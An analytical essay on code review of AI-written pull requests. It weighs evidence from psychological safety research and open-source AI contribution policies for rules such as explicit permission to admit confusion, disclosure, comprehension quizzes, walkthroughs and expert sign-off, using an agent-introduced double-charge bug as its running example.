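In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 77.8% of the 239 practitioners said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written changes became common. Most reviewers seem to want the submitter to explain a change before they review it. Of the practitioners, 56.9% wanted a clear description or statement of intent before reviewing an AI-written change, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. When a newcomer appeared to have submitted AI output without much involvement, 55.6% would first ask them to show that they understood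 it.

The paper calls the work that submitters leave undone "reviewability debt". A change may look complete even though nobody has worked out what it is for, tested its risky cases or agreed to look after it. The reviewer then has to do this work or approve without it. One respondent objected to submissions that save the author ten minutes but take the reviewer an hour. Another felt that submitters treat the reviewer "as a human debugger".

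Nearly two thirds of respondents (64.9%) said they were more likely to postpone or skip an AI-written change if its description was vague, and 51.0% said the same of very large changes that nobody had divided into sensible parts. This is evidence against the idea that overload leads straight to careless approval. But a fluent, specific description like the one on the payment change would not trigger this caution, and a reviewer with a speed target is less free to postpone anything.

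The submitter of the payment rewrite may also be short of time. He has several agents' changes to send out that day, and he knows the reviewer has worked on payments before. He checks that the tests pass, skims the diff and leaves the details to her because he expects review to find any problems. The reviewer has ten other changes waiting. She assumes the details are his responsibility, since he asked for the rewrite and will have to maintain it, so she focuses on whether the code is readable.

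A change can go through without anyone understanding it even if neither of them is mistaken about what the other understands. He might admit that he only skimmed the code, and she might admit that she did not trace a retry from start to finish. The change still goes through because each thinks the detailed check is the other's job, and nobody has told either of them otherwise.

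## Does explicit permission to say "I don't understand" change what people do?

Explicit permission would probably lead some reviewers to ask questions they now keep to themselves, but nobody seems to have tested it in code review. In the closest experiment, medical students questioned a surgeon's mistake far more often when he had welcomed their opinions than when he had told them to save their questions. Permission cannot help a reviewer who wrongly thinks she understands the code. It is also unlikely to help much if managers reward quick approvals or think less of people who ask questions.

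### What the team promises

Suppose the online shop's developers agree on a rule before the retry rewrite goes up for review. A reviewer who cannot follow part of a change may submit "I don't understand this" as her review, without having to find a fault or suggest a fix. The submitter must respond before the change can merge. Nobody, including the manager who writes her appraisal, will hold that review against her.

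If the submitter had no duty to respond, a reviewer's question could go unanswered until someone else approved the pull request. If the team didn't rule out a penalty for asking, she would still have to guess whether the question might be held against her. The team also has to agree to these terms in advance, because asking for permission to say she is confused would already reveal that she is.

The rule could correct a mistaken belief about what colleagues expect. A newcomer who thinks competent reviewers never need help would learn that her team disagrees. It could also make her less afraid of looking incompetent, since "I don't understand" would be a standard review outcome rather than a confession. Where reviewers stay quiet out of pluralistic ignorance, each wrongly assuming that the others understand, every public admission would show the others that they are not the only ones confused.

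The rule would not help the colleague who wrongly thinks he understands the retry code, because he doesn't know there is anything to admit. It also wouldn't give anyone the three hours needed to read 600 lines carefully. A reviewer who only skims the seventh file may not read enough of it to become confused.

This limits how much permission can achieve. In a hypothetical 100 approvals of code that the reviewer did not understand, 50 might be due to false confidence, 30 to lack of time, and 20 to reviewers who knew they were lost but were afraid to ask. If permission persuaded half of those 20 reviewers to speak up, it would prevent 10 of the 100 approvals. Nobody has measured the real proportions, so the benefit could be much larger or smaller.

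### Inviting questions during an operation

In *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (2014), Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues tested how a senior person's words affect whether juniors object. They used a simulator to teach 55 medical students to burn tissue before cutting it, then randomly divided them into two groups. Each student assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube.

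The surgeon encouraged 28 of the students with phrases such as "Your opinion is important" and discouraged the other 27 with phrases such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." The operation was otherwise the same. At one point he told the students to cut without burning. The researchers counted a student as speaking up only if the student questioned the instruction and did not cut.

In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students spoke up (82%), compared with 8 of 27 in the discouraged group (30%). A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few students. But there was no group whose surgeon said nothing either way. If 75% of students would have spoken up without any script, most of the difference came from the discouraging phrases, but if only 35% would have, nearly all of it came from the encouragement. A team that introduces permission has usually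 said nothing on the subject before, so it needs to know how much encouragement adds compared with saying nothing.

The students also knew the right procedure because they had just learned it. The payment reviewer knows only that she doesn't understand the change, and admitting this may be harder than pointing out someone else's mistake. The surgeon also spoke to each student in person during the same operation, while a team's written rule may be months old by the time a reviewer needs it. But contradicting a surgeon during an operation is probably harder than commenting on a diff. Reviewers may already speak up more freely than the discouraged students did, in which case explicit permission would have less effect.

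Other hospital research somewhat supports training people to speak up. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a literature review, found two studies in which junior doctors spoke up more after an intervention and three in which more people said they felt able to, which is weaker evidence. The review also lists two separate influences on speaking up: how safe people think it is and how much good they think it will do. The second is a reason to require submitters to respond, because a reviewer who expects no useful answer has little reason to ask, even if asking is safe.

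### One person who breaks the silence

A senior engineer who admits to being lost might do more than any written rule. In the experiments described in Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), people judged the lengths of lines in a group whose other members were working for Asch and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. According to FORRT's *Conformity*, a summary of this research, 75% of participants went along with the wrong answer at least once, and participants did so 32% of the time. That rate fell to 5% when one of the others gave the correct answer.

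Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2016) describes another version, in which the participant had a partner who answered correctly on the first six trials where the group was wrong. Participants had no trouble disagreeing with the group during those trials. When the partner then joined the majority, conformity rose to about a third, roughly where it had been without a partner. If reviewers behave similarly, a senior engineer will not help for long by admitting confusion once, at the meeting that launches the rule, and then approving everything without a question.

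Unlike Asch's participants, who could see the right answer, a confused reviewer can't tell whether the code is right. But her honest review would be "I don't understand this", so a colleague who says the same is still agreeing with what she privately thinks. She may need that support more than Asch's participants did, because Asch found that people conformed more when they were unsure of their own judgment.

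Many pull requests have only one reviewer, so there is no majority to resist. That reviewer has to learn what is normal from other reviews, and one senior engineer's admission on an unrelated change may affect them much less than a partner in the same room would. Asch measured what people did when an ally was present, so his figures do not show how far the effect of an example spreads.

### Teams where asking feels safe

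Surveys have tested the broader idea that people ask more questions when they don't expect to be punished for asking. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defined team psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking. She distinguished it from cohesion, because members of a close group may be reluctant to disagree. She also distinguished it from permissiveness, so a team can feel safe in this sense and still reject a lot of code.

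Edmondson surveyed 427 people in 51 teams at a manufacturing company. She measured psychological safety with questions such as whether their team often held mistakes against them. She also asked about learning behavior, her term for activities such as seeking feedback, asking for help and discussing errors. Teams that scored higher on safety also tended to score higher on learning behavior, with a strong correlation of 0.80.

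Some of that correlation probably comes from asking the same people about both, since someone who likes their team may rate everything about it highly. Edmondson therefore also asked outsiders who knew the teams' work, such as their customers, to rate the teams' learning behavior. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.60 with safety, which is still substantial. But their ratings of learning and performance had a correlation of 0.81, so the outsiders may have been judging how good each team was overall.

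The study was not an experiment. Feeling safe may lead people to ask for help, but people who ask and get a kind answer will also come to feel safer. Edmondson expected the belief that a team is safe to grow out of such experiences. In her earlier hospital study, a nurse in one team was not afraid to report drug errors to the manager, while a nurse from another team in the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!" Both teams could have had the same written policy on errors without it making the second nurse feel any safer.

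Nembhard and Edmondson (2006), in *Making it safe*, studied what leaders do by surveying 1,440 staff (46% of those invited) in 23 intensive care units for newborns in the United States and Canada. Doctors felt safer speaking up than nurses did, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists. The gap between doctors and the rest was smaller in units whose doctors asked for and valued other people's input. Differences in this behavior, as nurses and therapists rated it, accounted for 55% of the variation between units in average psychological safety.

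Nembhard and Edmondson argue that leaders must both invite contributions and respond to them with appreciation. People assume their views are unwelcome until leaders ask for them, and the invitation soon loses its effect if leaders react badly to what they hear. This is plausible, but the researchers combined asking and valuing into a single score, so they could not test whether one works without the other. If they are right, the submitter's reaction to the first few reviewers who admit they don't understand a change matters at least as much as the announcement that they may say so.

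*Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) reports a randomised trial, with over 1,000 teams and 7,000 employees at a healthcare company, which found that managers can raise psychological safety on purpose. Neither survey shows this. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Proven Tactics for Improving Teams’ Psychological Safety*, a control group of managers heard only that the company was studying meeting habits. Two other groups received emails encouraging them to hold regular one-to-one meetings. One group was to ask employees what mattered to them and where they needed support, and the other was to concentrate on getting tasks done.

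Meetings about employees' needs raised psychological safety, while Castro and colleagues found that meetings about tasks helped only where safety was already moderate. The trial is good evidence that a step as simple as emailing prompts to managers can change how safe people feel. But the managers held repeated private conversations, which takes much more effort than announcing a rule, and people who feel safer may still not ask about a line of code.

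Research on software teams has not filled the gap. In *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams*, Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues (2026) mapped 112 studies published between 2006 and June 2026. The studies link psychological safety to better communication, collaboration and software quality, and describe many ways to strengthen it. The researchers conclude that evidence on whether those practices work or last is still limited. Their search terms included general phrases such as "human factors", so they are unlikely to have missed a large body of trials just because those trials used another name for psychological safety.

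The closest work on code review itself is the study of engagement led by Alami. Engineers who saw their colleagues as safe and non-punitive were more willing to start a conversation about feedback, and less likely to avoid it or become defensive. This finding mainly concerns how code authors receive comments. It suggests that reviewers on a safe team would get better replies to "I don't understand this", but does not show that more of them would write it.

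### What review guides already tell reviewers

Google has had much of this rule in writing for years. Advinans' *What to look for in a code review*, a copy of one page from Google's public guide, tells reviewers to make sure they understand what all the code is doing. If code is so hard to read that it slows the review, they should tell the developer and wait for clarification before continuing. The page also reassures reviewers that Google hires great engineers and they are among them, so if they can't understand the code, other developers probably won't either.

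Google's *How to handle reviewer comments* also tells submitters to respond to such a comment by first making the code itself clearer. If that is impossible, they should add a code comment explaining why the code is there, and reply in the review tool only if a code comment would be pointless. Google Testing Blog gives the reason, which is that someone else will have the same question later. Google's *How to write code review comments* allows an exception when the reviewer is new to an area and normal readers of the code would already know the answer.

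Other organisations' guides include parts of the same norm. Apache Mesos' *Effective Code Reviewing* tells reviewers that they must understand and support the code they approve. ChainSafe's *Reviewer guide* also asks for full understanding, and lets reviewers break the company's fast-review rule when a change is too large. Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance* recommends asking questions rather than making statements, because the author may have had a good reason.

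If a guide requires reviewers to understand what they approve but doesn't give them permission to say when they don't, a confused reviewer may think she is failing at the job and hide her confusion. Google avoids this by treating confusion as information about the code. However, its guide doesn't promise that managers will ignore comments admitting confusion in appraisals, and a written norm is not evidence that people follow it.

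The guide also needs updating for AI-written changes. It allows reviewers to sometimes scan over "generated code", but not a function that a person wrote. This exception makes sense for code that a tool produces predictably from a specification, but someone who applied it literally to the retry rewrite could skim all 600 lines and claim to have followed the guide. Google may not update the guide, since it archived it in November 2025, according to gu-log (2026).

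### How a team could set it up

The team's senior engineers should say "I don't understand" before they ask anyone else to, and keep saying it when they review real changes. Carnegie Mellon University's *Research Affirms the Value of Psychological Safety in ICU teams* describes another intensive care study, in which staff felt safer where leaders were more inclusive. One of the researchers gives admitting uncertainty as an example of inclusive behavior. Senior engineers should only admit to confusion they really have, because colleagues will notice a performance. Daily AI-written changes will probably give them enough real examples.

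The review tool should then offer "not understood" beside the usual results. The choice would look like this:

| Result | What the reviewer states | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | She understands the parts she lists and is satisfied with them | The change can merge once reviewers have covered every part |
| Not understood | She could not follow the lines she has marked | The submitter clarifies them, and she or another reviewer reads them again |
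| Request changes | She has found something that should be different | The submitter changes it or persuades her that it is right |

A reviewer who doesn't understand a change and wants to block it usually has to request changes, even though she doesn't know whether anything needs changing. A separate "not understood" result lets her block the change without criticising it. If the team can't add this result to its tool, it can agree that a request for changes beginning with "Not understood:" means the same thing.

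A reviewer who lists the parts she checked can approve only those parts. Google asks people who share a review to note which parts each of them has covered. If the payment reviewer understands eight files but not the ninth, she can approve the eight and leave the ninth to someone who knows payments. The tool has to keep the change open until someone reviews that file. Otherwise two partial approvals might look like two full ones, and the faulty file might go unread.

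The list may also help a little with false confidence. The overconfident colleague would have to notice that he hadn't followed a retry from the first attempt to the second before he could write "I followed a retry from the first attempt to the second". But he could easily write something vaguer, such as "checked the payment function", and believe it.

Finally, the clarification should go into the code or the description of the change, in the order Google recommends, so the on-call engineer can find it without searching through old review comments.

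### The payment review with permission

With this rule in place, the reviewer reaches the seventh file and again cannot see why the code builds the key there. She finishes reading, chooses "not understood" and marks the line. She writes, "I don't understand why we make the key inside this function. I've checked the other eight files and they look fine to me." She has followed Microsoft's and Google's advice on tone by asking about the code rather than the submitter's judgment.

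The submitter first thinks the agent must have had a reason. He owes her a clarification, not just a reply, so he looks for that reason but can't find one. "I don't know either," he answers. "The agent moved it. I'll follow a retry through and see what happens."

He traces a purchase where the charge succeeds but the reply gets lost, and sees that the retry uses a new key, so the provider would charge the card again.

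To check, he changes the simulated provider so that it charges the card and then drops the connection. In the new test, the card is charged twice for one purchase. He moves the key back to where the purchase begins and passes it to every attempt, and the card is then charged only once. He adds a comment above the line: "One key per purchase. A retry must reuse it, or the customer pays twice." He also adds the lost-reply case to the description.

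"Now I understand it," the reviewer writes. She reads the seventh file again, checks the new test and approves the whole change.

She didn't need to suspect a double charge or know how to prevent one. Her admission worked because it led someone to follow the code through a case nobody had considered. A less careful submitter might have given a confident wrong answer and left the fault in place, so permission only improves the team's chance of finding such a fault.

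### Deadlines, stalling and reputations

Permission will mean little if managers contradict it. *Psychological safety in software workplaces* (2025), a literature review, lists time pressure among the things that make it psychologically harder to speak up in software teams. Carnegie Mellon's researchers likewise found that intensive care staff under more job strain felt less safe. A manager who asks whether the team can merge the change today and discuss the key tomorrow gives the reviewer much the same message as the surgeon who said to save questions for next time.

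Some evidence suggests that a supportive climate can help even when workload is heavy. In the study by Nembhard and Edmondson, psychological safety predicted how involved staff were in improving their unit, while the number of staff per bed did not clearly predict it. But 23 units are too few to rule out an effect of workload, and joining an improvement project is different from holding up a colleague's work an hour before a deadline.

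The team should therefore change whatever conflicts with the rule. A team with a speed target, for example, can exclude the time a change spends waiting for clarification. The team should also expect the rule to take some working time. Suppose the shop's five developers review 50 changes a week and mark one in ten as not understood. If each mark takes the reviewer and the submitter 20 minutes each, the team spends about three hours and 20 minutes a week. Most teams can spare that time, but a manager who promises permission without planning for it will soon be tempted to withdraw the permission.

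A reviewer who dislikes a change could also stall it by saying "I don't understand this," which is hard to disprove and which she could repeat after every explanation. The team can make stalling harder by requiring her to mark particular lines and say what she was trying to work out. If one round of clarification doesn't settle it, she and the author should talk. If that fails, a third developer can read the lines and decide whether someone with ordinary knowledge of the system could follow them. If so, another reviewer can take over. This would also help when a reviewer really lacks the knowledge to follow the code, because nobody would have to decide whether she was stalling.

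Juniors have more reason than seniors to distrust the promise that nobody will hold admissions against them. They will probably be confused more often, and the tool would keep a dated record of each admission. Even if managers agree not to count marks per reviewer, they may still remember the ones they have seen. The nurses and therapists in the intensive care units had a similar problem, and felt nearly as safe as the doctors only where the doctors deliberately included them. If juniors account for nearly all of a team's "not understood" results, its seniors may still be keeping quiet about what they don't understand.

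A junior reviewer could also ask privately by messaging the submitter, who would then put the clarification in the code without recording who needed it. Later readers would get the same benefit, but other juniors wouldn't see that anyone had asked. The team would lose some of the public examples that make asking seem normal, so it makes sense for seniors to ask in public even if juniors don't always have to.

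The objection most specific to AI-written changes is that the submitter may answer a reviewer's question by pasting in the agent's explanation. If asked about the key, the agent might say that a fresh key makes every request uniquely identifiable. That is true, but it also causes the double charge. A reviewer who already feels slow may accept the answer because it sounds expert.

ezyang explains why such a reply misses the point of the question. If ezyang only wanted the code fixed, ezyang could send the review comments straight to the AI and leave the submitter out. The review is supposed to bring two people to agree about how the system must behave, which for the payment code means that one purchase leads to one charge however often the server retries. Pasting the agent's answer doesn't show that the submitter knows this.

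The team can let submitters ask the agent, which may well find the fault if someone asks it to trace a retry after a lost reply. The team can also require submitters to check the agent's answer and respond with something the reviewer can check too, such as a worked example or a test. If the submitter still pastes in the sentence about unique requests, the reviewer can choose "not understood" again and ask which key the second attempt carries.

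## Which rules make understanding a condition of merging?

The most promising rules make a submitter or reviewer explain how a change behaves in a specific case before the change can merge. Open-source projects are quickly adopting rules that require people to understand the AI-written code they submit, but there is little evidence yet that these rules work. In an experiment on a milder rule, splitting large changes by purpose, reviewers raised fewer false alarms but did not understand the changes measurably better. Strict rules that apply only to AI-written changes can backfire, because they give submitters a reason to hide their use of AI.

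A comprehension check requires a submitter or reviewer to show that they understand a change before anyone merges it. It might help someone who wrongly thinks they understand the code, because it doesn't depend on them noticing their confusion, as permission to admit confusion does.

### Disclosing that AI wrote the code

Disclosure rules require less than that. Submitters state, usually in the pull request's description, that they used AI, and often which tool they used and how much of the code it wrote. Reviewers then know not to assume that the submitter had a reason for every line. According to *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), a study of how open-source projects govern AI contributions, disclosure helps maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, judge how much effort a review needs.

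*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) found AI policies in 245 of the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub and added those of 36 well-known projects and organisations, for a total of 281. Of these, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. Disclosure is compulsory in 48.8% and explicitly optional in 4.6%, and the rest don't mention it.

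Many policies require disclosure only when the AI's part was "significant" or "substantial". The Godot game engine's policy treats changes under 15 lines as trivial unless someone shows otherwise. A change that only moved the payment key would take about three lines, so it would fall below that threshold even though it could charge customers twice.

A disclosure takes the reviewer seconds to read, but it doesn't show that anyone understood the code. The submitter of the retry rewrite could truthfully write that an agent produced all of it and still not know why the key moved. Experiments have also produced conflicting results on whether knowing that AI wrote code helps people find its faults.

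Developers can easily evade the rule by saying nothing. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) reports explicit mentions of AI use in only 156 of more than 250,000 GitHub repositories searched. Many of those projects may not have used AI, and few had any rule about it, but the low count suggests that people seldom disclose AI use unprompted. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) concludes that developers treat crediting an AI as strategic communication, not simply as transparency. Some will not disclose AI use if doing so brings slower or harsher review.

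The Deno project, which develops a system for running JavaScript programs, tries to prevent this by promising not to penalize AI use, while rejecting pull requests that it suspects of undisclosed use. But *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers sometimes closed a pull request simply because it looked AI-generated, so a careful contributor's tidy code could be wrongly rejected.

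There is also a case against labelling AI-generated code, since a label might let the submitter blame the tool for any faults. Requests, a popular Python library, tells contributors to remove any line that credits an AI as co-author and to "take full ownership of every line". But without the label, the reviewer loses a useful warning, so a team that removes labels needs another way to check that the submitter understands the code.

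### Explaining the change without the AI

Stricter policies make submitters responsible for understanding what they submit. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) quotes the policy of Ghostty, a terminal emulator: "The human-in-the-loop must fully understand all code." Under that policy, people should not contribute if they can't explain, without AI tools, what their changes do and how those changes interact with the rest of the system.

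In the later study, Hora and colleagues found that 67.3% of policies require a high level of human involvement. That category includes policies that require human review or testing but don't mention understanding, so the share with a rule like Ghostty's must be lower. Most popular projects have no AI policy. Even if all 189 policies came from the 2,000 projects searched, they would cover fewer than one in ten. But AI policies are spreading fast. Of 92 files containing only an AI policy, projects created eight in 2025 and 84 in 2026.

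*You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) examines the reasoning behind the policies of 209 projects. Before AI, preparing a change took time and some knowledge of the project, so a submission was evidence that the contributor had made an effort. AI has weakened that evidence. Requiring contributors to explain their changes restores some of it and shifts back to them work that reviewers would otherwise have to do.

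For the retry rewrite, the rule could require the submitter to write the description himself, including what should happen when the provider charges a card but its reply is lost. The reviewer would then ask about anything she can't follow, and the change couldn't merge until he had answered from his own reading of the code.

The second part of the description matters most. If the rule only required him to say what the change does, he could write that it makes retries more robust and believe it. To describe what happens when the reply is lost, he has to follow the key from one attempt to the next, which may show him what he doesn't know.

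Some projects try to ensure that submitters understand their changes by banning AI-written discussion. In the data from Hora and colleagues, 27.8% of policies forbid AI-written comments, discussion or review replies, and 13.9% permit them. The maintainers of DuckDB, a database project, may hide comments they believe an AI wrote. Such a ban stops submitters from pasting in an agent's answer, but they can still reword it. The ban also hurts people who understand their code but write English poorly. Directus, another database tool, lets contributors use AI to draft, refine or translate what they write.

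A reviewer should therefore judge an answer by whether she can check it against the code, not by whether it sounds human. Reading the explanation and asking one follow-up question might take her five to fifteen minutes, but the submitter will need much longer if he hasn't yet read the 600 lines.

### What changes after a project adopts a policy

Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich analysed 385 AI policies and looked at what happened in projects that adopted them. According to Hora and colleagues, the benefits included more disclosure of AI use, more maintainer engagement and richer interaction during review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* describes the results as associations and adds that code-quality outcomes also differed.

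The rise in disclosure is unsurprising, because many of the policies require it. Richer interaction is more encouraging, because reviewers tend to ask fewer clarifying questions about AI-written code. But a project that writes a policy has probably become more concerned about review in general, so the policy may not have caused the difference. People can also discuss a change at length without understanding it.

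It is also unclear how strict a policy should be. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026), a comparison of policies at six large open-source organisations, proposes letting autonomous agents submit changes to test projects with weaker and stronger policies. Researchers would then measure misbehaviour, the time maintainers spend and the quality of the contributions. This would show which policies keep out bad submissions, but not whether a policy makes human submitters understand their changes better, because the submitters would all be agents.

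In open source, strict rules can drive away newcomers, who may give up after one bad experience. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a survey in which about 30% of people whose pull requests had failed said the experience demotivated them or discouraged further contributions. A rule about explanations will turn away some newcomers who understood their change but described it badly. Some projects go further and turn away nearly all outside contributors. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) lists Ladybird, a web browser that no longer accepts pull requests from outsiders, and tldraw, a drawing tool that reportedly closes them automatically.

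The *AI policy* of OpenCraft, a software company, is based on understanding and transparency, and warns that submitting code one doesn't understand shifts work onto reviewers. OpenCraft adapted it from an open-source project's policy but had to rewrite the part about suspected violations because, as its proposal for the policy put it, "We can't just close a colleague's PR and move on." A reviewer at a company can, however, send the change back and expect the submitter to learn from it, because the submitter will still be working there.

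### Smaller changes with one purpose

A team can also make changes easier to understand by limiting how much a reviewer has to follow at once. It can cap the number of lines in a pull request, or require each pull request to do one thing, so that a refactor isn't mixed with a new feature.

di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested splitting by purpose. They recruited 12 professional developers and 16 graduate students to review changes to a small Java game of about 3,000 lines. Everyone first added three features to the game to get to know its code. Half of them then reviewed a refactor and a new feature in a single pull request, while the other half received the same changes as two pull requests. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, after balancing for experience and prior knowledge of the game.

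Reviewers of the split changes reported fewer false positives and looked for context more. But they did not find more defects or show a better understanding of the reasons for the changes.

With 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Everyone also reviewed the same total amount of code in one session, so the experiment tested whether sorting the code helps, not whether reading less at a time helps. di Biase and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reviewers did significantly better on small changes, and another in which students given split changes did better on review tasks in about the same time. These findings give some support to keeping changes small, but not to the idea that splitting alone produces understanding.

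In the payment example, splitting the change would help only if the submitter noticed that moving the key changes how the program behaves. He could then put the move in a separate, short pull request, where the reviewer would be unlikely to overlook it. If he thought the move was only tidying, he would leave it in the refactor with hundreds of harmless lines.

A plain line limit is even easier to meet without helping anyone. He could tell the agent to split the 600 lines into three changes of 200. If the first change deleted the old key and the third created the new one, the fault would be harder to see.

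Agreeing on the purpose before the agent starts may be more useful. Ghostty, for example, expects a pull request to refer to an issue the project has already accepted. A reviewer could then compare the retry code with a goal a person chose, such as one charge per purchase, instead of a description the agent wrote afterwards. Few projects seem to use such a rule against bad AI contributions, since prior approval accounted for only 6 of the 188 countermeasures Hora and colleagues counted.

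### Checklists and written summaries

Checklists and reading strategies guide where a reviewer looks or in what order they read. They could help reviewers who skim out of habit or because the code looks tidy. For payment code, a team might ask reviewers to follow one purchase from the first attempt to the last retry, instead of reading the files in the order the tool shows them.

There is some evidence that reading order matters. Di Biase and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study in which reviewers who spent too little time reading through the whole program before examining its details took longer to find defects. A repeat of the study found a similar pattern. Better reviewers may be more likely to read the whole program first, so teaching the habit might help less than these results suggest.

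A checklist works best when its questions are specific. "Does a retry send the same key as the first attempt?" would expose the double charge, but someone must have already thought of that problem to write the question. "Have you considered error handling?" applies to almost any change, and a reviewer in a hurry can tick it without looking at the code. After fifty changes, ticking the boxes may become a habit too.

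Requiring a written summary leaves more of the work to the reviewer. Before approving, she writes two or three sentences about what the change does and follows one risky case through it. The overconfident colleague might write, "If the reply is lost, the server sends the request again with the same key." To be sure of that, he would have to look at the line that creates the key. The summary might take him five minutes, or five seconds if he pastes one from an AI. The team can make pasting less tempting by asking for a case that the submitter's description doesn't cover.

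Tools can supply some of the structure. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a review workspace that links each proposed change to what people asked for, the commitments it affects and the evidence that the change keeps those commitments. For the shop, one such commitment would be "one purchase leads to one charge". Ten people tried the workspace on projects from their own work and reported understanding agents' changes more clearly and quickly.

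These reports don't show that the participants understood the changes better. The researchers also compared three ways of presenting changes, using 60 responses from the same ten people. Decision scores were close to the maximum, so the tasks were probably too easy to show whether the workspace leads to better decisions.

### Quizzes

A quiz rule would ask the submitter, the reviewer or both a few questions about a change and block the merge until they answered correctly. A language model can write the questions. *VibeJam* (2026), which describes a platform for studying how people build websites with AI agents, reports a check of 27 generated questions, all of which were factually accurate.

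People scored 87.5% on questions about which features were in a website they had built with AI, but only 62.5% on questions about which functions its code contained, where guessing would have given 50%. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who used coding agents understood the resulting code less well than people who used chatbots, on three of four types of question. A team with a quiz rule should therefore test submitters as well as reviewers.

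Accurate questions aren't necessarily useful, however. A reviewer could name every function in the retry code without knowing that it charges customers twice. A better question would be whether the second request carries the same key as the first when a reply is lost. The colleague would say yes and get the question wrong. If he correctly said no, he would still have to realise that this is a bug.

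*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a test in which participants first solved programming tasks, some with a language model's help, and later saw the same code with four small alterations. The researchers initially hid that they were studying comprehension, so that participants wouldn't study the code unusually closely. Under a merge rule, that closer reading would be welcome, since a reviewer who expects questions may read more carefully even if the questions are poor.

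The quiz can be short. Participants in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) had two to three minutes to answer four multiple-choice questions about code they had already read. At three minutes per change, the shop's reviewers would spend two and a half hours on quizzes for 50 changes a week. A 600-line change would probably need more than four questions.

These experiments used questions to measure understanding, but no trial seems to have tested whether a quiz before merging prevents faults or rubber-stamping. Reviewsaur's figures on silent approvals describe the problem but don't measure the effect of the company's own quiz.

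The obvious way to cheat is to give the questions to an AI. A time limit makes that a little harder but disadvantages slow, careful readers. If the tool allows repeated guesses, people can also find the right answer by elimination. Developers who resent being tested by a machine will have a strong reason to cheat.

### Walking through the change together

A live walkthrough is harder to fake. The submitter and the reviewer look at the code together, and one explains it while the other interrupts with questions. This shows whether the person explaining understands the change, and if that person is the reviewer, the submitter can correct her. For the payment code, they might take turns following a purchase through a failed attempt and a retry.

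A walkthrough could also overcome the politeness that keeps people quiet, because asking why the key is there is expected. The submitter can prepare by memorising the agent's explanation, but he will have trouble if the reviewer asks about a case it doesn't cover. Rank can still interfere, though it may help to have the more junior of the two explain the code.

The evidence for walkthroughs is indirect. Neither the psychology experiments on explaining nor the focus groups on accountability show how many faults a walkthrough would catch.

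Half-hour walkthroughs of all 50 of the shop's weekly changes would take 50 hours of working time, because two people attend each one. That is more than the 43.5 hours the team would need to read all the code carefully. The shop has time for perhaps two or three walkthroughs a week. Open-source contributors in distant time zones may not be able to meet at all. The pair also has to write down what they learn, or the on-call engineer will find only a record of the approval.

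### Requiring approval from a particular person

Another kind of rule specifies who must approve a change. For sensitive code such as payments, the team lists one or two people who know it well, and the review tool blocks a merge until one of them approves. This prevents everyone from assuming that someone else will check carefully, and it sends the change to someone likely to know how idempotency keys work.

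Familiarity with the code seems to help. Di Biase and colleagues cite research in which developers who had previously changed a file made a higher proportion of useful comments when reviewing it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites evidence that reviewers' expertise is associated with better quality after release. These are correlations, though, and Meta's experiment with naming a reviewer gave no sign of more careful reading.

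Amazon reportedly made approval depend on the reviewer's seniority. In March 2026 its shopping site had several serious outages within a week. Fortune (2026) reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, had emailed staff about new safeguards, including sign-off by more senior engineers for AI-assisted changes. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, citing the Financial Times, the rule applied to changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

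Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports Amazon's reply that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that its root cause was an engineer's actions, not faulty AI-written code. If so, having senior engineers read AI-written code would address only part of the problem. Either way, the outages explain why a company might want such a rule but aren't evidence that it works.

Requiring senior approval can also overload the senior reviewers and lead them to rubber-stamp changes. Suppose two of the shop's five developers are senior, and AI writes all 50 weekly changes, averaging 174 lines each. The three juniors submit 30 of them, or 5,220 lines. At 200 lines an hour, the two seniors need about 26 hours to read these, or a third of each senior's working week. If the juniors review the seniors' 20 changes, they spend under six hours each. The team's total reading time is still 43.5 hours,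 but more of it falls on the two people who probably have the least time.

A senior engineer who has never worked on payments may find the retry code as convincing as everyone else did, and a junior who wants to avoid the queue can leave out that AI helped. Knowledge of the code is a better criterion for choosing reviewers than rank, and if the rule covers all payment changes, nobody has a reason to lie about using AI.

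### Choosing between the rules

The table compares the rules for the 600-line payment change. The minutes are rough estimates of what each rule adds to an ordinary review.

| Rule | Cause it addresses | Strength of evidence | Extra reviewer minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI use | Assuming the submitter had reasons for every line | Weak: policies go with more disclosure and discussion, and experiments on labels disagree | Under 1 |
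| Submitter explains a risky case | Submitter's lack of understanding, unclear ownership | Indirect: explaining exposes gaps in knowledge of everyday devices | 5 to 15 |
| Split by purpose | Large, tangled changes | One small experiment: fewer false alarms, no measurable gain in understanding | About 0 |
| Checklist or reading strategy | Habit, attention to style | Indirect: eye-tracking studies link reading order to speed in finding defects | 5 to 10 |
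| Reviewer writes a summary | False confidence | Indirect: the same psychology as for submitters | 5 |
| Quiz | False confidence, skimming | Experiments show that questions reveal gaps, but not that a merge rule works | 3 to 10 |
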